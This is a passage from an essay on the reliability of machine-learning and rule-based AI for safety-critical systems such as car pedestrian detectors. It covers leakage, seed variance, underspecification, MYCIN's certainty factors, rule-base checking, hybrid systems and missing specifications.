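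*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) reported leakage in 294 scientific papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Four of the listed papers had claimed that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, at predicting civil wars. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage largely disappeared in all four papers.

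The list covers research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, and its compilers were looking for faults, so it doesn't show how often carmakers make such errors. Its most useful lesson for assessors is that nobody could have found the civil-war errors by reading the papers, and Kapoor and Narayanan had to work through the code to find them.

### Choosing an architecture and its settings

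Most teams start from a published architecture that did well on a public benchmark. They justify this choice with a comparison that someone else ran on other data. Such comparisons are often unfair to the older method, because researchers may spend weeks tuning their own design and run its rival on default settings. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom corrected for this in a 2017 study of language models. They used a thorough automated search to tune a standard older design and found that it then beat several newer ones.

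Chance can also decide which of two systems scores higher. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) describes how Reimers and Gurevych reran two systems that pick out names in text, with published scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. Over many random seeds, the system with the lower published score generally did better.

The team must then choose settings for the architecture, such as the learning rate, the number of layers, how strongly to shrink the weights, and how to crop and recolour the images during training. Five settings with four values each make 1,024 combinations. If each run takes a day, the team may be able to try 40 of them, and it keeps the one with the best score.

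"We used a learning rate of 0.0003" gives the setting but not how the team chose it. They may have tried three values or three hundred, and an engineer may have narrowed the range by hand earlier and deleted the failed runs. An assessor needs that history because the best score from a long search deserves less trust than the same score from a short one, as the twenty-model example below shows.

### Training the same recipe twice

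Suppose the team has settled the data, the architecture and the settings, and runs the training twice. It will probably get two different networks.

Part of the difference between training runs is deliberate. Besides the starting weights, the random seed sets the order of the images and the random distortions that many teams apply so that the network does not rely on incidental details. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image network with 500 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Accuracies around 90.5% were about as common as those around 91%. Training longer did not narrow the spread after the average had stopped improving.

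The order of training examples can by itself greatly affect what a network learns, at least in a contrived case. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) trained networks with identical starting weights on a toy task and changed only the order of the examples. With two of the orderings, the networks usually learned a rule that worked on new examples. With ordinary random ordering, they memorised the training examples and learned no such rule, and a deliberately unhelpful ordering prevented any learning.

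Fixing the seed removes these differences but not all variation, because computers round the results of arithmetic. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

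A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units and combines their partial results. The grouping depends on the hardware, and sometimes on which unit finishes first. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further sources of variation. Some chips calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two, and some replace extremely small numbers with zero. Different makes of processor generate different random numbers from the same seed.

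These differences are tiny, but training magnifies them. Slightly different weights give slightly different slopes, which move the weights to slightly different places, and the next step starts from there. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing the starting weights by a single bit led to vastly different final models.

According to Coakley and Gundersen, Pham and colleagues found that hardware and software effects alone could change a network's overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and its accuracy on a single class of images by up to 52.4%. The second figure is more worrying for a braking system, because a team that checks only overall accuracy would not notice such a change.

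Coakley and Gundersen have since measured the effect of seeds on a much larger scale, with 186 experiments of 100 runs each, covering image classification and forecasting of time series such as electricity demand. Scores often did not follow a bell curve, and the forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as the image models. Among the image models, a good average score did not predict how much individual runs would vary. Most earlier studies had used three to ten runs, which is too few to find rare failures. If 2% of seeds produce a bad model, five runs will miss the problem about 90% of the time.

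Some engineers think people exaggerate the difficulty of reproducing a model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports the US Software Engineering Institute's view that careful control of seeds and parallel execution reduces the "myth" of irreproducibility to well-understood engineering problems. It also describes work by Chen and colleagues, who reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly. Ordinary tools can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, though generally not across different processors.

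Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn claim to have removed that limit too. They fixed the order of every sum and every training example for a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Anyone can replay a single training step on an ordinary computer and check the result against the published one, bit for bit. Fixing the order slows the computation somewhat, and checking the whole run would take many volunteers.

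A carmaker that accepts slower training can now rebuild its detector exactly, so the claim that nobody can repeat a training run is out of date. Exact repetition helps the carmaker trace a fault and show that the declared data produced the delivered network. It helps much less with prediction, which process control also requires, because retraining on added images can change every weight even if the seed stays the same.

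Seed variation can also look worse than it is. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that seeds that scored unusually well on one set of test images did no better than average on a second set. Much of the spread in scores therefore came from which images were in the test set, and the networks were about equally good. This is reassuring for a detector that will be used on the same kinds of scene it was trained on, but the result did not hold when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

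### Underspecification

The best-known study of the problem, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), is about that exception. A training recipe is underspecified when it can produce models that score alike on held-out data but behave differently in use. One of the paper's examples involves epidemics.

In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of cases at first grows at a rate of

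β − 1/D

where β is the number of people whom each carrier infects per day and D is how many days a carrier stays infectious on average. Take two invented diseases. Carriers of the first infect 0.5 people a day for 5 days, so the growth rate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Carriers of the second infect 0.4 people a day for 10 days, and the rate is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The early case counts are the same, and no amount of early data can tell the diseases apart. Yet at the peak the first infects about 23% of the population at once and the second about 40%. Someone who fits the model to early data has to pick one pair of numbers, and the data give no reason to prefer it.

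D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network with millions of adjustable numbers, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, so by the usual measure they were interchangeable. On pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. If those scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would be about 11 points apart.

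The average fell from 75.9% to 19.7% because the networks had not learned to handle pixelated images, a case of distribution shift. How well they handled these images also varied from network to network, although the ordinary test had not distinguished them. This second problem is underspecification. The researchers found the same kind of variation in models that detect diabetic eye disease when they tested them on images from an unfamiliar type of camera, and in models that classify skin conditions when they compared results by skin type.

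For the carmaker, this means that two detectors with the same score may differ in how well they work with raindrops on the lens. If few of the held-out images were taken through a wet lens, the team will choose between the detectors without knowing about this difference. A larger test set gathered in the same way would measure the score more precisely but still wouldn't reveal the difference.

Later work has limited the claim without overturning it. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) retrained five kinds of model with new seeds on three tabular datasets, such as records used to predict high blood pressure. Accuracy hardly changed, even on data from a different population, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all but a handful of cases. Overlapping intervals are a fairly forgiving test, but they suggest that the effect is small for some kinds of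 data. A camera-based detector, however, resembles the ImageNet networks more than it resembles a model trained on health records.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) extended the finding from test scores to mathematical proofs. Verification tools can sometimes prove that no small change to a given input will alter a network's answer. The success rate of these proofs varied greatly between seeds of the same model. A developer who proves something about one network and then retrains it will have to prove it again.

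### Picking the best of twenty models

Suppose the team trains 20 detectors that are in truth equally good, each right on 95% of images. It scores them on 2,000 held-out images and keeps the winner. Each detector should make about 100 errors, but a detector may be lucky or unlucky in the images it meets. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that luck, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0049

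or 0.49 percentage points. The best of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 0.9 points too high, at 95.9%. It seems to make about 82 errors, and on 2,000 fresh images it would make about 100 again.

In practice the detectors share training data and tend to fail on the same difficult images, so the images favour or harm all of them together, and the winner has less of a lead. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two detectors, the average overstatement is

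1.87 × 0.49 × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 0.65 points. With a correlation of 1, the detectors make identical errors, so selection adds no bias.

The harm comes from reporting the winner's score as though the team had trained only one detector, not from choosing the winner, since all 20 were equally good. If the carmaker requires 95.5%, the winner will probably appear to meet the requirement even though none of the 20 does.

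The bias is much larger for rare cases. Suppose each detector finds 80% of wheelchair users, the held-out data contain 20 of them, and the team picks the detector that finds the most. If errors are independent, the chosen detector will find 19 of the 20 on average, so the team would report a detection rate of 95% when the true rate is 80%.

The same problem affects research papers that compare methods and announce a winner. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites work on medical imaging by Christodoulou and colleagues, who estimated that the claim to outperform other methods had more than a 5% probability of being false in 86% of papers on classifying images and 53% of papers on outlining structures in them. These are the shares of papers whose evidence was weaker than the usual standard, not the shares whose claims are false. The estimate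 does not include the variation between seeds, which raises the amount of evidence needed.

### Compressing the winner

The winning detector may be too large or too slow for the computer in the car. A common solution is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. If the weights in a layer lie between −1 and 1 and the chip allows 255 levels, neighbouring levels are about 0.008 apart, and quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest one. Another is pruning, which deletes the weights that seem to matter least.

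The developers choose how many digits to keep or weights to delete, and often a small sample of images to set each layer's range. They usually justify the result by showing that accuracy has barely fallen. But compression can introduce more errors than the fall in accuracy suggests, because it also corrects some. Suppose the original made 100 errors on the 2,000 images and the compressed version makes 104, with only 80 errors in common. Compression has then corrected 20 errors and introduced 24, and any of the 24 may be a missed pedestrian whom the original detected.

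Hooker and colleagues found in a 2019 study of pruned image networks that overall accuracy stayed similar while behaviour changed considerably on a narrow subset of the images. Evidence about the original detector therefore does not automatically apply to the compressed one in the car. The team has to repeat its tests on the compressed version, preferably on the target chip, which may round numbers differently from the machines used for training.

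### When search by experiment is sound engineering

LeCun answered the alchemy charge by saying that this is what engineering looks like, and for much of the process he has a good case. Drug companies screen thousands of compounds without a theory of why most of them fail. Testing the winner on data that played no part in the search gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on data of that kind, however the team found it. Whether the 20 detectors came from a theory or from random choices, a test on 2,000 fresh images would give the same estimate, about 95%.

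This defence works only if the team has recorded the search and the test is independent. Some industry practices meet both conditions. A team can log every run, including the failures and the ranges it searched, so that an assessor can see how many candidates it tried before choosing one. It can reserve an evaluation set from places that appear nowhere in the training data, as one engineer interviewed by Babu and colleagues recommended. It can train with many seeds and report the full spread of results, and it can test the compressed detector instead of the larger model it came from.

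Other practices fail. Splitting video frames at random does not produce an independent test set, and neither does repeatedly re-splitting the data, which one of the engineers named as a cause of leakage because it leaves no valid data for the final test. A comparison with an untuned rival can mislead even if it is fully recorded. Selecting data by undocumented habit fails because there is no record of how the data was chosen, even if the resulting dataset is excellent.

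Even a well-recorded search with an independent test can miss differences between models that the test data don't reveal. All 50 of D'Amour's networks would have scored nearly the same again on fresh ImageNet photographs. Their scores diverged on pixelated photographs, but someone first had to think of testing with them.

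## Whether the charge also fits knowledge-based AI

The first well-known critic to call AI alchemy was talking about written rules, even though knowledge-based AI looks like a way around these problems because developers who write a system's rules know what they put into it. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) attacked programs that manipulate symbols by rules that people supply, an approach now called symbolic AI.

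### Dreyfus's argument and Papert's reply

Dreyfus saw the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, with quick success on easy tasks followed by very little progress. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the chess program he had written with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and the main result was to show how complicated language is.

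Dreyfus blamed AI's difficulties on a difference between computers and people. A chess player notices that a rook looks weak, and only then works through possible moves. Dreyfus argued that the noticing draws on a vague awareness of the whole board, and that nobody had shown it to be a fast, unconscious search. He also thought digital computers could not tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, or tolerate ambiguity. He expected programs to keep improving at fully explicit tasks, such as simple logic, but thought no digital computer could translate ordinary language, because translation depends on context that nobody has spelled out.

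The alchemists' success in distilling quicksilver from what seemed to be dirt encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold. In his view, AI researchers were making the same mistake of reading too much into early success.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a furious MIT memo, Seymour Papert (1968) denied that the field had stagnated. He complained that Dreyfus relied on old experiments and treated the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work. He also asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where existing ones had failed. A chess program had beaten Dreyfus while Dreyfus's paper was in press.

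Neither man proved entirely right. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline and largely through the extra capacity Papert had in mind. Translation and image recognition improved most after developers stopped writing the rules and trained networks instead. That supports Dreyfus's doubts about explicit rules, but the networks run on digital computers, which he had ruled out.

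Dreyfus's charge also differs from the one in Rahimi's 2017 speech. Rahimi complained that machine learning works but nobody can explain why. Dreyfus thought symbolic AI did not work, and that more of the same would never reach its goal. His argument has little bearing on whether a modest rule-based system is well built, and deciding when a railway signal may turn green is the kind of explicit task he thought programs could handle. Whether Rahimi's charge applies to such systems depends on how people build them.

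### How an expert system gets its rules

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes how engineers help experts build a system that other people later use for advice. After interviews with the expert produce a first set of rules, the engineer runs them on past cases. When the program's advice differs from the expert's, the engineer and the expert look for the rule responsible, change it or add another, and run the cases again.

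Suppose the chemical-plant adviser described earlier recommends a shutdown during a routine pressure test. The expert objects, and the engineer adds "unless a pressure test is in progress" to the rule. Nobody had mentioned pressure tests in the interviews because everyone at the plant knows about them. Fixing the rule this way is trial and error, much like adding 3,000 umbrella images to the training data, except that the expert and the engineer can both read the change and explain it.

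MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, shows where the method gets harder. Its developers began work in the 1970s, and it advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the team's own account of the project, the doctors who supplied the rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The team therefore gave most of its rules, of which there were eventually about 500, a certainty factor. This is a number between −1 and 1 for how far the evidence should lower or raise belief in the conclusion. When two rules with positive factors a and b support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them like this:

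combined factor = a + b(1 − a)

With factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves belief 0.4 short of certainty, and the second closes half of that gap. Applying the rules in the other order gives the same result.

### Why the certainty factors were unsound

The formula counts evidence twice when two rules rely on the same underlying fact. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) uses the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.5, the formula gives 0.875 for the three together, even if all three journalists copied the same source. In that case there is only one piece of evidence, and the factor should stay at 0.5.

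Heckerman also describes a man whose neighbours phone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. One rule concludes from the calls that the alarm is ringing, and another concludes from the alarm that there is a burglar. Then the radio reports an earthquake, which could have set the alarm off. The man should now be more confident that the alarm is ringing and less worried about a burglar. The rules instead raise both beliefs, because the second rule applies regardless of why the program believes the alarm is ringing. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary would not fix this, because it would also apply when nobody has phoned. Each rule looks sensible alone, so a reviewer would probably pass it. Heckerman and Horvitz argue in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* that uncertain rules are modular in their syntax but rarely in their meaning.

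A different flaw affects ranking. A positive factor measures how much of the remaining doubt the evidence removes:

factor = (new probability − old probability) ÷ (1 − old probability)

Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, shows that ranking hypotheses by certainty factor can put them in the wrong order. If evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9, its factor is 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5. If the same evidence raises another from 0.2 to 0.8, its factor is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The second hypothesis ranks higher even though it is less probable.

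Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, worked out the conditions under which certainty factors agree with probability theory. The pieces of evidence for a hypothesis must be independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, and the rules must form a tree. He judged that these conditions rarely hold in practice.

The way the team chose the numbers resembled the trial and error that Rahimi criticized in machine learning. Victor Yu, the doctor who wrote the meningitis rules, had to adjust factors while looking for a scale that worked with the combining formula and with MYCIN's cutoff, which ignored beliefs of 0.2 or less. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints emails from 1976 in which a colleague reports that Yu had since stopped adjusting factors when he disliked a result and looked for missing information instead.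 Bill Clancey, a teammate, still objected that nobody had a sure intuition of how 0.05 differed in practice from 0.1. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the system.

In about 1977 the team also patched the formula for conflicting evidence, which had subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. Under the original formula, eight or nine supporting rules might bring belief to 0.999, and a single contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just under the cutoff. The new formula gave about 0.99 for the same evidence.

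### Why MYCIN performed well anyway

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program against doctors on ten difficult meningitis cases. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each recommended treatment, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 recommendations without knowing who had made them or that one source was a computer.

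The evaluators rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN covered every treatable infection, as did three of the specialists and the treating doctors. The blinding makes this a good test for its time, but MYCIN received only two more favourable ratings than the best specialist, 52 to 50. Ten cases are far too few to support a claim about rare errors. If they had been a random sample, a program that missed a treatable infection in a quarter of cases would have had about a 6% chance of missing none.

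A 1979 experiment by Clancey and Greg Cooper helps explain why the unsound numbers did so little damage. They rounded the rules' factors to coarser scales and reran the ten cases. With steps of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. With only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that MYCIN's chains of rules were short, that many conclusions came from a single rule, and that one drug often works against several organisms.

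Certainty factors therefore resemble batch normalisation in that they worked without the sound basis their users would have liked. But Adams found the hidden assumptions with a few pages of algebra about a year after the inventors published the model, and the team could explain why the flaws mattered little in its own field. That explanation does not cover every field. Adams warned that the model could do worse elsewhere, and it might well do so in a plant adviser with long chains of rules and no equivalent of a broad-spectrum antibiotic.

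### XCON and the cost of change

Large rule bases are hard to maintain even when their rules carry no probabilities. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to check customers' computer orders and work out how the parts should fit together. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that it had grown to about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year. The company had found XCON harder and harder to change and was rewriting it in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

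The difficulty comes from how such rules interact. A rule runs when the facts in the program's shared memory match its conditions, then alters those facts, which can trigger or block other rules. If several rules match at once, the program may prefer the one with the most conditions. A maintainer who adds a condition to one rule can then change which rule runs first without touching any other rule. This would be a serious weakness in a safety-critical system, since the FDA traced most software-related medical device recalls to changes made after release.

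### Checks on a rule base

However, rule-based systems allow controls that a trained network does not. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a separate program that explained and justified MYCIN's actions to the doctor. A team can also keep a history of each rule, including its author, its source, the reason for each change and the cases the team reran afterwards.

A readable rule may still omit the reason for it. A rule might forbid tetracycline for children under eight without mentioning that the drug discolours growing teeth, and someone who doesn't know this can't judge when an exception is sensible. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that only deeper knowledge can support such links between data and conclusions, and that making this knowledge explicit helps people understand and modify the system. Developers can fix the omission by writing the reason down.

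Computers can also check the rules against one another. XCON's 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs, which is hopeless for a human reviewer and easy for a machine. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* lists several faults to look for, and the plant adviser could contain any of them:

- Conflict: when the pressure is above 12 bar and the backup pump is running, one rule advises shutdown and another advises carrying on.
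- Redundancy: two rules have the same conditions and the same conclusion. If both have certainty factors of 0.5, they count the same evidence twice and give 0.75.
- Subsumption: one rule advises shutdown above 12 bar, and another advises it above 12 bar at night. The second adds nothing.

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, built a rule checker for ONCOCIN, which advised on cancer treatment. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987), in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, describe a similar program called CHECK, which found gaps that both the engineer and the expert had overlooked. If a system has rules for three of the four combinations of high or low pressure and open or shut valve, a checker can report that the fourth has no rule. CHECK also looked for circular rules, such as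 one that infers a blockage from high pressure and another that infers high pressure from a blockage, and for conditions that nothing could satisfy.

For some classes of rules, engineers can go further and prove a safety property. Railway interlockings, which control signals and points, have a finite number of states, and most of their conditions are either true or false. A tool can often prove that no sequence of permitted moves leads to green signals on two conflicting routes. The proof covers every case within the model, which testing could never do for the pedestrian detector.

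Structured methods control the earlier, human part of the work. Developers using CommonKADS, which came out of European research projects, model the organisation, the task, the people and systems involved, the knowledge, the communication between them and the software design. The knowledge model separates facts about the domain from the steps of reasoning. For example, it keeps the fact that a stuck relief valve causes high pressure apart from the diagnostic strategy "list the possible causes, then test each one". A reviewer can examine the two separately, and an engineer who replaces a valve can update the facts without rewriting the strategy. The method makes development steps easier to state and trace, but following it is not evidence that the finished rules are right.

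### Whether the rules are true

None of these checks can establish that the rules are true of the world. If a refit has lowered the vessel's safe limit from 12 bar to 9, a rule base built around 12 may still be free of conflicts, gaps and loops. A proof that the adviser always recommends shutdown above 12 bar will still be valid, but the vessel may burst at 11. To find the error, someone has to compare the rules with the plant.

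Asking more experts helps, but experts disagree. In MYCIN's evaluation, four of the eight specialists chose penicillin alone for one patient, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Rules can also depend on ambiguous words. MYCIN asked doctors whether an earlier dose had been "adequate", and the rule worked as intended only if they meant the same by that word as the rule's author.

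A check for gaps covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. If no rule mentions a frozen pressure sensor, the checker will not report a missing combination, and the adviser will treat a stuck reading of 8 bar as normal. In 1984 the computer scientist John McCarthy gave a medical example. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of fluid loss first. McCarthy expected a doctor to know this, but when a system acts without a doctor, nobody is there to supply the missing knowledge.

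| | Knowledge-based AI | Data-based AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | People write the behaviour down, but the rules can interact in ways nobody intended | Labelled examples or rewards stand in for a detailed specification |
| Justification | Developers can give a reason for each rule, though they often fail to record it | Developers can justify the training recipe and cite test results, but cannot give reasons for individual weights |
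| Repeatability | The same rules and inputs normally give the same answer, but a second round of interviews may give different rules | Exact retraining is possible with strict controls; otherwise each run usually gives a different network |
| Traceability | Each conclusion leads back to particular rules, and each rule can lead back to an author | Data and code are traceable, but a particular behaviour rarely leads back to identifiable weights |
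| Outside expected conditions | Sometimes no rule applies, which software can detect; sometimes a rule applies wrongly | The network usually gives an answer anyway, and may give it with high confidence |

The charge of alchemy partly fits knowledge-based AI. Its developers also work by trial and error, good interviewing is a skill that is hard to write down, and MYCIN's certainty factors had no sound basis. Developers can correct most of this with records, reviews and automatic checks, and a sounder theory of uncertainty was available to replace the factors. But they often cannot write adequate rules, which is roughly the limit that Dreyfus had in mind. For example, nobody has produced a usable set of rules for recognising pedestrians in camera images.

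### Hybrid systems

A hybrid system combines learned parts with hand-written ones. Juliette Mattioli of the aerospace and defence company Thales and her co-authors proposed in 2022 to combine data-driven and knowledge-based AI in safety-critical systems, and Thales has promoted the approach as hybrid AI. The approach is attractive for a car, because a network can find the pedestrians and written rules can decide when to brake. How much control this gives depends on where in the system the rules are applied.

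Suppose a rule limits the car's speed so that it can always stop before the nearest object. If v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration, the stopping distance is

v × t + v² ÷ 2a

At 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 7 + 14 = 21 metres to stop. Engineers can justify every term, trace the rule to a hazard and prove that the software implements it correctly. But the rule uses the distance to the nearest object that the network has detected. If the network misses a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, the software will apply the rule correctly and let the car continue.

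Developers can instead apply rules to the network's output. In 2022, Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote 243 logical requirements for a collection of road videos, including that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Leading networks often violated them. Developers can add a penalty for violations to the training loss, but this only discourages violations, and the size of the penalty is usually chosen by experiment. They can also add a final step that corrects the output until it meets every requirement. This guarantees that the output is consistent, but it can still be wrong, for example if the network reports a red light as green only.

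A third arrangement trains the network through the rules, and it can fail in a less obvious way, which Marconato and colleagues described in 2023 as "reasoning shortcuts". Suppose a car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light, and the training data show only whether it should have stopped. The network may learn to report pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops every time, so neither the rule nor the test score reveals the mistake. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians. Labelling pedestrians and lights separately would reduce the risk, but it brings back the cost and errors of labelling.

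Many hybrid systems treat the network's concepts as independent to make the calculation faster. In 2025 van Krieken and colleagues proved that such a system cannot represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts, so it may be unable to represent uncertainty about whether the network has detected a pedestrian or a light. The independence assumption also undermined MYCIN's certainty factors, though there it concerned pieces of evidence.

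Hybrids control errors much better when the hand-written part can check the whole answer. AlphaGeometry2, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2025, uses a language model to suggest extra points and lines for a geometry problem and a rule-based engine to derive the proof. It solved 42 of 50 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. A bad suggestion from the language model wastes time but cannot produce a false proof if the engine is sound and the problem has been translated correctly into the engine's formal language. The engine can check the whole proof because mathematicians have defined exactly what counts as a valid one, whereas the carmaker has no such definition of a pedestrian for its rules to check.

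## Missing specifications

Carmakers train networks to recognise pedestrians because nobody has managed to write a definition of a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) illustrates the difficulty. "Two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, connected properly and standing up" describes something that is almost certainly a pedestrian, but it leaves out a wheelchair user and a man whose head is hidden behind a sign. "Less than 8 feet tall" fits practically every pedestrian, but also fits dogs and dustbins. A program using the first description would also need definitions of a leg and a torso, which raise the same problem. People seem to learn such categories partly from examples, and training on examples works where rules have failed.

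Without a written requirement, verification has nothing to compare the result with. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, lists 83 methods for developing software, and Salay and Czarnecki worked out how many of the verification and testing methods would still apply to a learned component. They gave double weight to the methods that the standard highly recommends. With a readable design but no specification, about half of the methods of each kind still apply. With a specification but no readable design, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do. The pedestrian detector has neither a specification nor a readable design, a combination they did not score. Their figures don't measure how much each method contributes to safety, but they suggest that a missing specification limits testing far more than an opaque network does.

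### Whether data can stand in for a specification

Salay and Czarnecki reject the view that labelled images are the specification. The rule "The reversers stay stowed unless the aircraft is on the ground" covers every flight, including flights nobody has imagined, whereas 100,000 labelled images cover only those images. Nobody can guarantee that they represent the road, and the most dangerous situations will be scarce among them because they are rare in life. Training does not amount to verification either. The training program adjusts the network until it agrees with the labels, so agreement shows that the adjustment worked, but not that the labels define the right behaviour.

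In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima and two colleagues at the car-parts maker Denso accept that the specification is missing and try to rebuild it from data, treating the test data as the requirement and the training data as the design. They propose that the developer and the customer agree at the start on what the test data must contain, based on where the system will operate. Engineers would then collect training data to meet that target, find the network's weak points and collect more data.

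Their invented example divides the test data into 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. The network must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each at night, because they assume that pedestrians matter most by day and vehicles matter more at night. Those rates are far too low for a braking system, but the format is useful because somebody must state the expected conditions in advance, so engineers can later notice when the road no longer matches them. The usual practice of splitting one pool of images into training and test data doesn't specify those conditions.

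Salay and Czarnecki's objection applies to this proposal too, since test data are also a finite set of examples. If engineers keep adding training data until the network passes a known set of test images, they will end up fitting the network to those images. The requirement therefore has to be the description of the test data, which someone can use to collect new images for the final test. Kuwajima and his colleagues concede that engineers have no organised way of describing the expected environment and no standard process for designing training data. They point to a catalogue of 1,469 hazards for computer vision as a possible checklist, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

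### Three places where the intention gets lost

Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. They give three causes: the system's environment is complex and unpredictable, the system itself is too, and engineers are handing over decisions that used to rest on human intuition or ethical judgement. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down in case a child follows, but few people would think to write that down as a requirement.

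This gap between intention and written requirement existed long before machine learning. Examples include the thrust-reverser rule that required load on both wheels and the Ariane 5 documents that left out the new rocket's trajectory. Learned components have this gap and two others.

Developers can start with a correct requirement, such as "detect Covid-19", and still train on the wrong data. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from early in the pandemic, when developers trained networks to detect the disease in chest scans. A widely used set of scans of healthy patients came from children. The networks learned to tell adults from children, which separated the Covid-19 scans from the healthy ones very well.

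Even with good data, the training objective may reward something other than what developers want. Suppose one pedestrian detector misses ten people, all more than 100 metres away, and another misses eight, all within 20 metres. A loss that counts every miss equally favours the second detector, though a driver would prefer the first. Developers can give nearby people more weight, but then they have to decide how much more. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, warn that such a mismatch between what designers want and what a model has learned can make the whole system behave in unintended ways.

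### From "do not hit pedestrians" to a set of images

Even without a definition of a pedestrian, engineers can specify a good deal about the detector. Rueß and Burton suggest working backwards from the part of the car that decides when to brake. Let S be the safety envelope, the set of situations known to be safe. The requirement on the detector is then:

for every situation x in S, perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

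Here perception(x) is what the detector reports about the situation, and wp(controller)(S) is the set of reports that lead the controller to keep the car inside S. In other words, the detector must always report something the controller can act on safely. Rueß and Burton describe this as an early idea that still needs to be tried on real systems.

This example applies it with invented figures. A (J) marks each choice that requires judgment because no calculation or measurement settles it.

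1. Requirement for the car: nobody can meet "do not hit pedestrians" literally, because a person may step out from behind a van 5 metres ahead. The engineers write instead that the car must stop for anyone in its path whom it could have seen in time (J).
2. Conditions: the car will drive at up to 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), by day and night, in dry weather and rain, but not in snow (J).
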